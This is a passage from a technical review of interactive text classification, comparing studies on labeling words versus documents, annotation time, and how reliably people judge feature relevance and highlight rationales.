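Suppose "the" occurs 1,000 times in the ads with an average entropy of 0.3, "parking" 100 times with 0.5, and "sauna" twice with 1.0. Total uncertainty ranks "the" first, at 300 against 50 for "parking" and 2 for "sauna". The plain average ranks "sauna" first. Weighted uncertainty, using natural logarithms, gives about 2.1 for "the", 2.3 for "parking" and 0.7 for "sauna", so the learner queries "parking".

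Entropy should be measured for each prediction before averaging. If a model is certain about every message containing "the", and half of those messages are about hockey, its average prediction for the word is 50–50. A measure based on that average would rate "the" as an excellent word to ask about, although no answer could help.

The experiments simulated ten minutes of work, with retraining after each minute. The simulation allowed 4 seconds to label a feature, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label one word of text, based on the researchers' observations of users. The oracle skipped any feature that was spread over too many labels. The two tasks were to mark 11 kinds of information in apartment ads and 13 fields, such as author and title, in research citations. The table gives the final percentage of words and other tokens that each method labeled correctly. Every method except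 the one in the first row used GE.

| What the learner asked about | Apartment ads | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ads or citations, most uncertain first | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Random features | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| Most frequent features | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Top words from a topic model | 71.4 | 85.0 |
| Features similar to labeled ones | 65.9 | 79.2 |
| Features unlike labeled ones | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 73.6 | 88.2 |
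| Highest weighted uncertainty | 74.6 | 88.1 |

Weighted uncertainty beat labeled instances by 16.7 points on the ads and 4.9 on the citations. Much of this gain came from choosing which features to ask about. On the citations, random features were only half a point better than labeled instances, and weighted uncertainty added the other 4.4 points. Simple methods also did well on the ads, where asking about the most frequent features came within three points of the best result. But on the citations it was worse than random choice, and only the uncertainty measures did well on both tasks.

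The advantage on citations took time to develop. In the early rounds, the uncertainty measures picked frequent features that the oracle was more likely to skip than randomly chosen ones. At the start, a model can be uncertain about a feature either because it hasn't learned enough or because the feature doesn't indicate any label.

Marking every word of a text is also unusually slow, which favors labeling features in these tasks. At 0.7 seconds per word, an annotator can mark about 860 words in ten minutes, or roughly seven apartment ads. Assigning a single class to a whole document takes much less work, so the gap of 16.7 points probably doesn't carry over to ordinary classification.

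### Asking about words and documents together

In Raghavan's *tandem learning*, the annotator alternates between labeling some documents and answering questions about words that often occur with labeled words or already have large weights. The similar-features row in the table shows the results for a simplified version of this rule. It did poorly, probably because questions about words that resemble labeled ones are easy to answer but add little information. The original rule updates its list of words after every answer, so this is not a complete test of tandem learning.

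Druck and colleagues made another rough comparison on the 20 newsgroups. Tandem learning had reached an average F1 of 0.354 with 12 labeled documents and up to 100 questions about words. GE reached 0.477 with 100 candidate words from a topic model and no labeled documents. Both used oracles, but the systems differed in so many ways that the comparison cannot show whether the questions or the training method caused the difference in F1.

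An earlier version of tandem learning, by Raghavan and colleagues, provides some evidence about when to stop asking about words. In each round, the learner picked ten candidate words by information gain, computed from the labeled documents and the five unlabeled documents it most confidently placed in the category. The researchers simulated users by replaying answers they had collected from people. In separating cars from motorcycles, the learner always asked about "car" at some point, and did so in the first round 70% of the time. It asked about "bike" within five rounds 80% of the time. For stories about Hurricane Mitch, feedback on words after the tenth round added almost nothing.

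Other researchers call this combination *active dual supervision*. In *Uncertainty Sampling and Transductive Experimental Design for Active Dual Supervision*, Sindhwani, Melville and Lawrence (2009) represented a collection as a network that links each document to the words it contains. Labels spread along the links in both directions, so every word and document gets a score on a scale from one class to the other. Uncertainty sampling can then pick the document or word whose score is closest to zero.

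Asking about the most uncertain items worked for documents but not for words, because a word with a score near zero is often neutral. The oracle could label only the 100 most informative of 1,500 words and answered "don't know" to the rest. After 200 questions about baseball and hockey, asking about the most uncertain words had found 1.2% of the words the oracle could label, or about one word. Random choice had found 13.5%, and asking about the most certain words had found 58.2%.

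The result seems to contradict the success of uncertainty in the experiments on ads and citations. Druck, Settles and McCallum suggest that the two studies measured different things. A word's own score behaves like an average of predictions, and the average for "the" can look uncertain even when each prediction is confident. Sindhwani and colleagues also counted a wasted question as much as a useful one, whereas the other study counted skipping a feature half as much as labeling it.

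Asking about words the model is already certain of often only confirms its predictions. Sindhwani and colleagues also tried choosing the words that best represented the whole collection, without considering any labels. On three newsgroup tasks, this method found only 26% to 35% of the words the oracle could label, but they seemed more useful than those found by the certainty-based method. On movie reviews, it did worse than random choice because it picked words like "action" and "drama", which indicate a film's genre but not whether the reviewer liked it.

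They then mixed questions about documents the model was uncertain about with questions about words it was certain about, choosing between the two at random with a fixed probability. Each document cost 1 unit and each word 0.2. For baseball and hockey, 200 questions about documents cost 200 units. When 40% of the questions were about words, the learner reached the same accuracy for about 130 units. For movie reviews, a mixture with 80% documents was more accurate than either kind alone. For messages about medicine and space, words alone gave the best model at a fifth of the cost of documents. No single mixture suited every task, and the researchers found the best one for each task only by trying them all.

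Labeled words may be especially useful when one class is very rare, a problem that Attenberg, Melville and Provost (2010) address in *Guided Feature Labeling for Budget-Sensitive Learning Under Extreme Class Imbalance*. If one document in 10,000 belongs to the class, an annotator would have to read about 10,000 random documents to find the first example. Uncertainty sampling helps little at that stage, because a model trained without examples of the class can't identify documents that might belong to it. A person who knows the subject can immediately name a few typical words. Most of the other simulations avoid this problem. Raghavan and colleagues, for instance, gave their learner one document from each class at the start.

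### Conflicting results for GE

Settles compared GE with the naive Bayes classifier used in DUALIST, giving each method the oracle's top ten words for each class and no labeled documents. On baseball and hockey, naive Bayes with the EM step reached 96.9% accuracy and GE reached 49.9%, about the same as guessing. Druck and colleagues had reported an F1 of 0.954 on the same task. F1 and accuracy should be close on two classes of equal size.

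The two studies used different numbers of labeled words, which this table gives in parentheses after each score. Scores from Druck and colleagues are F1 multiplied by 100, and those from Settles are accuracy.

| Task | GE, topic-model words (Druck and colleagues) | GE, oracle's words (Druck and colleagues) | GE (Settles) | Naive Bayes with EM (Settles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 91.5 (11) | 95.4 (50) | 49.9 (20) | 96.9 (20) |
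| Mac or PC | 81.7 (10) | 85.5 (44) | 50.5 (20) | 90.2 (20) |
| Movie reviews | 62.3 (5) | 79.7 (44) | 68.8 (20) | 72.0 (20) |
| WebKB, four classes | 61.5 (18) | 77.4 (89) | 22.2 (40) | 67.8 (40) |
| 20 newsgroups | 66.7 (270) | 70.4 (494) | 49.7 (200) | 70.7 (200) |

The number of words can't explain the gap, because in the earlier study GE did well on baseball and hockey with only 11 words, about half as many as Settles gave it. The choice of words wasn't the problem either, since naive Bayes learned the task from the same 20. The network method of Sindhwani and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.95 with about 11 words in the same setup that Druck and colleagues used.

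Settles points out that classifiers like naive Bayes generally need less data than classifiers like logistic regression to reach their best accuracy. In further tests, naive Bayes was better with five to 20 words per class, and GE was often better with more than 30. That pattern might explain a difference of a few points, but not why results were no better than guessing on some tasks and reasonable on others.

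A failure in training seems more likely. Settles used the version of GE in MALLET, an open-source toolkit, and its settings may have differed from those in the earlier study. Training may also have stopped at a poor local optimum. On a task with cars and motorcycles, GE averaged 90.8% accuracy and naive Bayes 97.6%, yet the difference was not statistically significant over ten test splits. GE's accuracy must have varied a great deal between splits, as it would if training sometimes failed. Identifying the cause would require running both versions on the same words.

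The 49.9% is therefore poor evidence that GE can't learn from a few words. Settles's preference for naive Bayes has better support from the four collections where GE clearly worked. Naive Bayes was still 3 to 7 points more accurate on these, although only two of the differences were significant. It also trained about 40 times faster. The EM step accounted for much of its accuracy. Without that step, naive Bayes scored 90.5% on baseball and hockey and only 50.1% on the 20 newsgroups. Pooling multinomials performed almost identically on the two-class tasks, so how the classifier represented labeled words mattered less than its use of unlabeled documents.

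### When more feedback lowers accuracy

Poulis and Dasgupta varied how selective the simulated annotator was. They tested six collections, including medical abstracts and Brazilian web pages. For each class, they first trained a classifier on the true labels to find words that favored the class. They kept a word only if at least a fraction α of the documents containing it belonged to that class. With α = 0.5, "goal" would count as a hockey word if at least half the messages containing it were about hockey. Whenever the simulated annotator labeled a document, it also marked every word in the document that was on the list for its class, which is more thorough than most people would be.

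The learner received 500 documents in 20 batches. Feedback on a few predictive words improved F1 on all the collections, and the improvement shrank as labels accumulated. The methods that applied feedback to whole topics were particularly helpful when there were few labels. One of these methods used the topic model to label documents when its confidence was at least 75%, then trained a linear classifier on those documents and the ones the annotator had labeled.

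A generous list (α = 0.5) helped the classifiers improve quickly at first but reduced accuracy somewhat once there were plenty of labeled documents. Stricter lists (α ≥ 0.9) reduced this loss. The pattern fits the earlier finding that the best vocabulary grows with the number of documents, since in both cases guidance that helps at the start becomes restrictive later. Poulis and Dasgupta kept the penalty on relevant words at 1/20 throughout, so they did not test whether gradually restoring the full penalty would prevent the loss.

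Settles found that on three of four collections, increasing the number of labeled words from ten to 100 improved accuracy much more than adding 100 labeled documents did. The exception was Reuters, where Settles also saw extra labeled words reduce accuracy. Settles attributes this exception partly to the collection, because earlier researchers had classified its topics well with only three or four words per topic.

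However, Raghavan and colleagues found that the best vocabulary for Reuters averaged more than 8,000 features, even with seven labeled documents. The two findings are compatible because an SVM can give a weak word in its vocabulary a weight near zero, while DUALIST treats every labeled word as an equally strong clue.

The oracle had to keep labeling after it ran out of good words, but Settles expected people to label words only while they felt confident and then turn to documents.

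## Timed experiments with human annotators

The labeling times that simulations assume come mostly from a few small experiments with people. A labeled word could add more accuracy than a labeled document, which would be a gain per answer. Even if it adds less, it could take so little time to label that ten minutes of labeling words still improves accuracy more than ten minutes of labeling documents, which would be a gain per minute. Anyone paying for the work cares about the gain per minute. Plots of accuracy against the number of labeled documents show neither gain, because they leave out the effort of labeling words.

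### Seconds per answer

Raghavan and colleagues recruited six graduate students, five of them in computer science, and two employees of an information technology company. Five of the eight understood document classification, but none had worked with these collections. Each person did two or three of five tasks. For each task, the researchers mixed the 20 most informative words and phrases with much less informative ones and showed them one at a time. The person then classified 15 documents, reading only as much of each as necessary.

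Participants took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document, about five times as long. The ratio varied little, from 4.4 for company earnings to 5.6 for cars and motorcycles. Longer documents took only slightly longer to judge, presumably because people stopped reading once they recognized the topic. The researchers regard 2.8 seconds as an upper limit, since people might judge words faster in a list, where the other words give some context. But participants found words harder to judge than documents, rating their ease at 3.8 and 4.2 respectively on a five-point scale, and people who knew little about a topic generally found the words very hard.

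Later studies of document classification found a somewhat smaller difference in speed between labeling words and labeling documents. Druck and colleagues timed three people and found that labeling words was 3.7 times faster. In an experiment by Settles with five people, labeling a word took 3.2 seconds and labeling a document took 10.8, a ratio of 3.4. Typing in a new word took 5.9 seconds. Dismissing an ambiguous document took 9.9 seconds, nearly as long as labeling one, because the person still had to read it.

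The ratio is much larger when people have to mark every word of a text. The users that Druck, Settles and McCallum observed would take as long to mark an average apartment ad as to label 20 features.

Poulis and Dasgupta argue that people who are already reading a document can point out relevant words with essentially no extra effort. If so, even a small gain per answer would be worthwhile, but they did not time anyone. In their user study, five annotators labeled 50 random messages and chose relevant words from a list or typed in their own. The annotators chose worse words than they passed over in only one newsgroup, which was for items for sale. On average, 63% of the messages containing a chosen word belonged to that group, against 76% for the other words, because some annotators confused these messages with ones about cars or computer graphics. Poulis and Dasgupta did not report the accuracy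 of a classifier trained on these answers, so the study cannot show a gain per answer or per unit of time.

### Replaying people's answers

Raghavan and colleagues stored their participants' judgments and replayed them in a simulation, so they could repeat each experiment with different starting documents. In each round, the learner received the true label of one document, queried the participant's stored judgments on ten words, and scaled up the words marked as relevant.

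This procedure differs from real use in two ways. Participants had judged only a small set of words, so the learner could not benefit from other words they might have recognized. The simulation also used correct document labels, which left out participants' labeling mistakes. One participant with no background in finance often confused stories about earnings with stories about acquisitions, but her judgments about words still raised efficiency on the earnings task from 0.10 to 0.29.

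Across all participants, efficiency on baseball and hockey rose from 0.29 to 0.54, close to the oracle's 0.59. But efficiency compares learning curves by the number of labeled documents, so it ignores the time people spend on words. By the seventh document, participants have had as many as 50 words to label. At their own speeds, these take two to three minutes, longer than the seven documents take. In the same total time, a person could label 16 to 18 documents if they labeled no words.

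The last column of this table gives the estimated F1 score for that many documents, assuming F1 rises linearly between the published scores for 7 and 22 documents.

| Task | Efficiency, documents only | Efficiency, with people's words | F1, 7 documents | F1, 7 documents and up to 50 words | Estimated F1, documents only, same total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
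| Cars or motorcycles | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Company earnings | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Middle East politics | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

On four of the five tasks, most of the gain disappears after accounting for the time spent on words. This estimate is rough, because people would probably get through a list of ten words faster than ten separate screens, which would favor words. Accuracy also tends to rise fastest at the start, so a straight line may underestimate the gain from the extra documents.

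The hurricane task is different because very few stories in the collection are about Mitch. With document labels alone, F1 was only 0.08 after 22 documents, while a participant could recognize the hurricane's name in a couple of seconds. This fits the argument that labeled words are most valuable for rare classes.

Annotation time also depends on when the questions about words stop. If they continued until the 22nd document, a person would spend more than nine minutes judging up to 200 words, compared with about five minutes judging the documents. Feedback on words after the tenth round added almost nothing for this hurricane, so the later questions would mostly waste time.

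The researchers ran the same simulation on ten news events from the TDT3 collection, and average efficiency fell from 0.14 to 0.11. However, no participant had judged words for nine of these events. The words came from topic descriptions by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied the collection, and included the names of the people, places and organizations involved. They raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.24 after seven documents, but by only 0.04 after 22. The drop in efficiency is therefore evidence mainly about using a written description as a word list, rather than about people's answers to a learner's questions.

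### Words alone against documents alone

Druck and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback more directly by training a separate classifier on each. Three people each worked on three tasks: baseball or hockey, Mac or PC, and medicine or space. For each task, they first labeled or discarded 100 candidate words from a topic model, then did the same with 100 documents that the learner chose by uncertainty sampling. As in their simulations, Druck and colleagues used GE to train on the words and entropy regularization to train on the documents.

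After 100 questions of each kind, the classifiers trained on words were only 1.0% more accurate on average. The main advantage of words was that people answered questions about them 3.7 times faster.

In the best case, one person's classifier for the Mac and PC task was more accurate after 30 seconds of labeling words than after 12 minutes of labeling documents. Another person reached 90% accuracy on baseball and hockey after labeling words for 90 seconds. Labeling documents for the same time gave around 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

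These are the most striking of nine comparisons, and they are partly due to a weak baseline. The document classifier's accuracy often jumped from one half-minute to the next, which Druck and colleagues attribute to the brittleness of existing methods for learning from unlabeled data. A steadier method might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also changed the training method along with the kind of feedback, so it cannot separate their effects.

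The fixed order probably favored documents. Druck and colleagues put the words first for this reason, as participants would know more about the task by the time they reached the documents. One participant had particular trouble with the words, perhaps because the topics were unfamiliar, and the researchers suggested letting people look through some data first. That might improve the answers, but it would take some of the time that labeling words saves.

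Druck, Settles and McCallum tested three people on the harder problem of labeling every word in a text. One person worked on apartment ads and two on research citations. Each person tried three interfaces, with five two-minute rounds of labeling on each:

- In the first interface, people marked the parts of whole ads or citations. They could select a stretch of text and label it with a single key.
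- The second showed one feature at a time, with examples of it in context and the model's current predictions.
- The third was a grid that grouped features in fives. Features in a group occurred in similar contexts, so they often needed the same label.

All three people trained more accurate models by labeling features than by labeling whole texts. The grid gave better results than single features for both people who worked on citations, but slightly worse results for the person who worked on ads, who found the definitions of the ad labels imprecise. With only one or two people per task, the comparison between the grid and single features is only suggestive.

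The researchers also published part of a session on the apartment ads. Labeling ten features, including "call" as *contact* and "deposit" as *rent*, raised accuracy from 46.5% to 60.5%. Labeling nine more raised it to 67.1%. Fully labeling 22 ads gave 66.1% accuracy and would take about half an hour at 0.7 seconds per word.

These times leave out retraining. With four waits of four to six minutes between the five rounds, ten minutes of labeling features became 26 to 34 minutes. Labeling whole texts also involved waits, of three and five minutes, so feature labeling still did better on total time. The researchers note that people can do other things while they wait, but so many interruptions make it harder to keep a task in mind.

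### When people can choose what to label

Settles removed most of the waiting by using the faster training method in DUALIST, and let people decide how to divide their time. Five members of Settles's research group labeled three collections: university web pages, newsgroup messages on four scientific topics, and movie reviews. They used three versions of the tool on each collection. The first offered words and documents, the second offered only documents chosen by active learning, and the third offered only random documents. Each session lasted six minutes, and nobody could see the accuracy of the classifier they were training.

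For each person and collection, Settles compared the full version with the two document-only versions. The full version was clearly better in 13 of these 15 trials, and often came within 90% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the labels. Settles measured accuracy against elapsed time, so this is direct evidence that the full version achieved higher accuracy in the same amount of time.

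In the two exceptions, the full version did about as well as the others. One person typed in only four words for the movie reviews and never answered the questions about suggested words, so the classifier learned mostly from documents, as in the other versions. The second person, labeling web pages, answered questions about suggested words but added none. This person's unbalanced word labels biased the classifier. 71% of them were for course pages, apparently because words for that class seemed easiest, and they included poor clues such as "instructor", which also occurs on faculty pages.

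People spent most of the first three minutes on words and then did more work on documents. Settles suggests that they ran out of obvious words and found documents easier to interpret. This agrees with his prediction and with the replayed experiments, where people's most useful words came up early. But six minutes is too short to tell whether people would return to words once the classifier had learned more and could suggest better ones.

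Labeling words may also have made people faster with documents. They took 9.7 seconds to label a document in the full version, 10.0 in the version with only actively chosen documents, and 12.3 in the version with random documents. Dismissing a document took 7.5, 10.7 and 15.4 seconds, respectively. Perhaps the columns of words reminded people what to look for. However, Settles reports a significant difference only between the full version and the random-document version, and those two also differed in how they chose documents.

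The participants were a favorable group for this test because they were members of a machine learning research group and probably had a good idea of which words would help a classifier. They also chose the order of their sessions and used the same collections several times, so practice could have affected the comparison.

Settles also had people try harder tasks. In one, the classifier had to decide which sense of a word a sentence used, such as "hard" meaning difficult or "hard" meaning solid. After ten minutes on each of three ambiguous words, accuracy was between 78% and 83%. The user had labeled an average of 76 sentences and 32 words or phrases for each. Sorting Twitter messages into positive, negative and neutral gave 65.9% accuracy after 20 minutes. These trials show that the tool can be useful beyond easy newsgroup topics. They don't show how much the labeled words contributed, because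 Settles didn't run a document-only version for comparison.

### Repeating the experiment with 171 people

Settles and Zhu (2012), in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, tested whether the results would hold for ordinary internet users, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person used only one version of the tool, so practice with one could not carry over to another. After they removed spammers and people with technical problems, 73 people remained for the science messages and 98 for the movie reviews. The sessions lasted six and ten minutes.

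The larger study confirmed the gain per minute only on the science messages, where people with the full version trained significantly better classifiers after about four minutes. On the movie reviews, the three versions gave similar results, and the full version seemed to lag slightly behind actively chosen documents.

Results on the movie reviews varied widely around the average. The best quarter of people using the full version did much better than the best quarter of those with documents only. To explain the differences, Settles and Zhu examined how people had spent their time, and found that typing in words mattered more than answering questions about suggested ones. Of the 32 people with the full version, 11 typed in no words, 13 typed in 1 to 15, and eight typed in 21 to 62. Those eight trained better classifiers than the people who had only documents.

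In a regression on the movie reviews, each typed word was associated with an increase of about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, so 30 words would correspond to 6 points. The number of suggested words that people labeled had no clear effect. On the science messages, a better balance of labeled words between classes seemed to matter more, though the evidence was weaker.

Typing a word takes nearly twice as long as clicking on one, but it may be worth the extra time because a person can supply a word like "oscar" that the learner did not suggest. The study doesn't establish that typing caused the improvement. Participants chose how many words to type, and those who typed many may have known more about movies or tried harder. An experiment that assigned some people to type words would separate these explanations.

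### Newer tools and stronger competitors

*KeySI* (2026) tests feedback on words in a quite different system, a tool for adjusting text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent documents in many current language systems. Eight people made the adjustments with keywords in one version and with whole documents in another, with a limit of ten minutes. Everyone finished with keywords, in an average of 3.35 minutes. With documents, the average was 7.30 minutes, and two people did not finish. Participants also reported a lower workload with keywords, although five of the eight said that documents were better for understanding the topics. Keywords were about twice as fast, which is a smaller ratio than the earlier ones for single answers, but it covers a whole task.

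*DALL* (2026) presents a system in which people tag short passages and write labeling functions, with help from active learning and a large language model. In a comparison on 10,000 texts, it was about as accurate as existing labeling systems and took substantially less time. Because the system combines several kinds of help, this result does not isolate the time saved by tagging passages.

A larger experiment gives less support to keywords. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people with no programming experience were asked to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person first labeled 100 comments as a personal test set. They then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods, in random order: labeling example comments, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to a large language model.

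The keyword filters had an average F1 0.036 higher than the filters trained on examples, but the difference was not significant. After five minutes, the difference was only 0.005. Keyword rules were more precise, but participants found them more mentally demanding and frustrating than labeling examples. Describing the comments to the language model worked better than both methods, with an F1 0.141 above examples and 0.105 above keywords. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current one would probably do better.

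This experiment differs from the earlier ones in two ways. A keyword rule removed every comment that matched it, whereas a labeled word is evidence that a classifier can weigh against other words. The classifier trained on examples also used embeddings from a pretrained model, which the older classifiers lacked, so a label on one comment could affect its predictions for comments with similar meanings but different words. That reduces the need for a person to point out each important word.

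Participants still preferred keywords for blocking a specific topic, such as news of a distressing event, because they could list the relevant words and know what the filter would remove. Several people also returned to keywords when the language model interpreted their descriptions too broadly. They rewrote their prompts as lists of particular insults, hoping the model would catch different spellings without removing milder comments.

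## How reliable people's feature judgments are

People's quick answers about words are useful only if most of them are right, and a right answer is harder to define for a word than for a document. A newsgroup message's true class is the group its author posted it to, but no such record exists for words. Researchers therefore compute reference answers from the labels of the whole collection, usually by information gain, and score people's answers against them.

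### What the answer key rewards

The answer key counts any word that predicts the class in one collection as relevant, even if it does so by accident. For example, one hockey fan wrote many of the messages, so the signature "Dave" could rank among the best words for predicting hockey. An annotator who rejected it would be marked wrong, although the word is useless for classifying messages from elsewhere.

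Information gain also depends on how common a word is. Suppose "goaltender" occurs in 2% of hockey messages, "puck" occurs in 30%, and neither occurs in baseball messages. The two words are equally reliable signs of hockey, but the gain is only 0.01 bits for "goaltender" and 0.17 bits for "puck". Most people would call "goaltender" relevant, which could count as a mistake under the key.

The test also needs a cutoff for which features count as correct. Raghavan and colleagues counted the 20 highest-ranked words and phrases for each task as correct, so the 21st would have counted as wrong. The wrong answers on their list ranked much lower, so there were few close calls. This makes the test easier than real use, where a learner suggests many middling words.

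### Precision, recall and kappa

For feature judgments, precision is the share of a person's marked words that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that the person marked. The table compares people with an SVM trained on 50 documents chosen by uncertainty sampling. Kappa measures how much the people agreed with one another.

| Task | Precision, people | Precision, SVM | Recall, people | Recall, SVM | Kappa |
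|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Company earnings | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Middle East politics | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

(The last recall figure for the SVM is the one in the article. The five rows above it average 0.36.)

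People who had read no documents thus recognized more of the important words than an SVM trained on 50 documents, which would take a person about 12 minutes to label. But the comparison favors people, because their short list contained all 20 correct answers, while the SVM apparently had to find them in the whole vocabulary. Even so, the SVM had better recall than people on the hurricane task.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

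kappa = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the share of words on which two people agree, and p_c is the share on which they would agree if each marked as many words as they actually did, but at random. Suppose they judge 40 words and agree on 34, or 85%. If each marks half the words as relevant, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each marks only four words, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, the average kappa of 0.68 in the table is "substantial" agreement, though only two or three people judged each topic.

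People can agree closely with each other and still miss many of the right words. On the hurricane task, kappa was 0.86, but people missed 44% of the words in the key. Because they disagreed so rarely, they must mostly have missed the same words, so asking a second person would have recovered few of them.

### Why people accept too many words

Druck and colleagues also scored their three annotators, on both words and documents. For words, precision averaged 0.62 and recall 0.96. The annotators labeled nearly every word in the key, but also many words outside it. For documents, precision was 0.95 and recall 0.72. The annotators rarely gave a document the wrong class, but they discarded many as ambiguous. One labeled only 37% of the Mac and PC messages correctly, mostly because of skipping.

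The low precision for words is largely due to the oracle's strict threshold. The oracle accepted a word only if its information gain exceeded the average for the 200 best words in a two-class task. A few very informative words raise that average, so probably well under half of the 200 would pass. The researchers inspected the words that people had accepted but the oracle had not, found them moderately relevant, and suggested that a less strict oracle might even lead to better classifiers.

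The two studies agree on precision but not on recall, which was 0.65 in one and 0.96 in the other. The choice of candidate features probably explains much of the difference. Druck and colleagues took their candidates from a topic model, which tends to pick out words typical of a subject. Raghavan and colleagues started from the most predictive features, whether or not a newcomer could recognize them. Recall therefore depends on which features people are asked about as well as on who is judging them.

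### Where the errors come from

People make some errors because they don't know the subject. In the study by Druck and colleagues, one annotator had an average precision of 0.48, against 0.68 and 0.69 for the other two, and the researchers suspected that this annotator was unfamiliar with the topics. In the study by Raghavan and colleagues, participants rated their own expertise at 2.4 out of 5 on average, and those who knew little found words very hard to judge.

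However, people can sometimes judge words well even when they don't understand the classes. The participant who confused earnings stories with acquisitions found 14 of the 20 relevant features and wrongly marked five others as relevant. Her precision of 0.74 and recall of 0.70 were both above the average for the task. Raghavan and colleagues explain that she only had to decide whether a word like "shares" was likely to help tell classes apart, not whether it pointed to earnings or to acquisitions. Her confusion would probably have affected her answers if she had been asked to name a class for each word. Relevance marks may therefore suit people who know a subject only roughly.

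Other errors come from showing words without context. A person who knows the subject well may still not recognize "ct" as an abbreviation for "cents". One participant said that words would have meant more in context. Annotators can supply context themselves if they keep the task in mind. All three of Druck and colleagues' annotators labeled "period" and "shots" as hockey, although neither word suggests hockey on its own.

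People also differ in how sure they want to be before they mark a word. In the study by Raghavan and colleagues, precision and recall varied considerably between participants, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.15. Based on a survey after the task, the researchers attributed this variation to how cautious each participant was. Two people could therefore hold the same beliefs about every word and still give quite different answers.

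Words that fit two classes cause a different problem, because a person who labels such a word with only one class is correct but incomplete. In the study by Settles, one participant labeled "instructor" only as a course word, and most of that participant's labels were for course pages. Precision and recall for single words don't measure this uneven coverage, since every label could be correct even if most belong to one class.

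### Agreement on highlighted passages

These studies involved eight, three and five people. Research on rationales uses larger samples. It also tests a harder judgment, because annotators have to find the evidence in a text and decide where it begins and ends.

*Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) compared four annotators on movie reviews. Their classifications were 92% to 97% accurate, but they differed much more in how much they highlighted, averaging from 5.0 to 11.4 passages per review. Of the passages marked by the annotator who marked the fewest, 80% overlapped with a passage marked by the annotator who marked the most, compared with only 40% in the other direction. So the two mostly agreed on the clearest evidence, and the second annotator marked more besides. For each annotator, between 76% and 91% of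 passages overlapped with a passage from at least one of the others, but the measure is lenient because a single shared word counts as overlap.

Annotators used a few passages as evidence for opposite conclusions. One highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another highlighted part of it as a reason to call the same review negative. A classifier that counts words would receive "flaws" as evidence for both classes.

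Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, tested whether better instructions would make people more consistent. They recruited 332 people online to classify the same ten movie reviews and highlight their reasons. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of people. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha for the labels was 1.0 on six of the reviews and at least 0.8 on the rest, but for the highlights it averaged only 0.28 to 0.35. Six differently worded sets of instructions made little difference.

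Individual habits affected how much people highlighted more than the wording of the instructions did. Among people given identical instructions, a quarter highlighted less than 8.8% of the words and a quarter highlighted more than 18.2%. The interface also had a large effect. The median participant marked 14.2% of the text when people could drag the mouse across several words, but only 5.7% when they had to click each word separately. People who could drag tended to mark whole phrases such as "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click tended to mark just "worst movie". Asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" often reduced this to "worst", and raised alpha from 0.29 to 0.38.

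Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much text to highlight, and nearly everyone marked the same few words in each review. But a program that treats every highlighted word as relevant would also learn from the longer highlights that "I", "have" and "seen" are signs of a bad movie.

People may also highlight different words because they have different reasons in mind. *LiTEx* (2025) examined highlights in a task where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two annotators read an explanation of the answer and marked the words that supported it. On 201 items, the words that both marked made up 89% of the words that either marked. Their overlap with the highlights already in the data set was lower, at 66% and 71%. Giving annotators the reason first seems to make highlighting much more repeatable, though the original annotators may also have followed different rules.

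People sometimes agree more on highlights than on labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for two collections of social media posts. In HateXplain, where three people judged each English post as normal, offensive or hate speech, alpha was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. (*Learning to Explain*, a 2026 paper on the same data, reports 0.46 for highlights.) In a Brazilian collection with two expert annotators, alpha was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

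### Can people say how strong a clue is?

There is little direct evidence on whether people can judge how strongly a word indicates a label. Druck and colleagues doubted that people could, and didn't ask them to. None of the studies described so far compared a person's estimate that, say, 90% of messages with "puck" are about hockey with the true proportion.

Another way to measure strength is to count how many people mark each word. Muscato and colleagues call the result a *soft* rationale. It gives every word a graded value, while the usual method keeps only the words that a majority marked. They trained neural networks on both kinds and concluded that softer rationales generally worked better.

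Their detailed results are more mixed. For one training method on HateXplain, accuracy was 69.6% with majority labels and highlights, and 68.4% with a graded version. The graded version came closer to the proportion of annotators who chose each label, but it also used graded labels, so the highlights may not be the cause. The number of people who mark a word also reflects how obvious the word is, which may differ from how well it predicts the label. Everyone might mark "season" as a sign of hockey, even if it is a weak one.

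### Language models in place of people

A language model could label features at almost no cost, and it could probably identify "cents" as a possible meaning of "ct". Several recent studies test this idea on data tables, where each feature is a named column such as age or income. The model picks useful columns from their names, sometimes with summary statistics. This is close to asking for relevance marks, since the model doesn't have to name a class.

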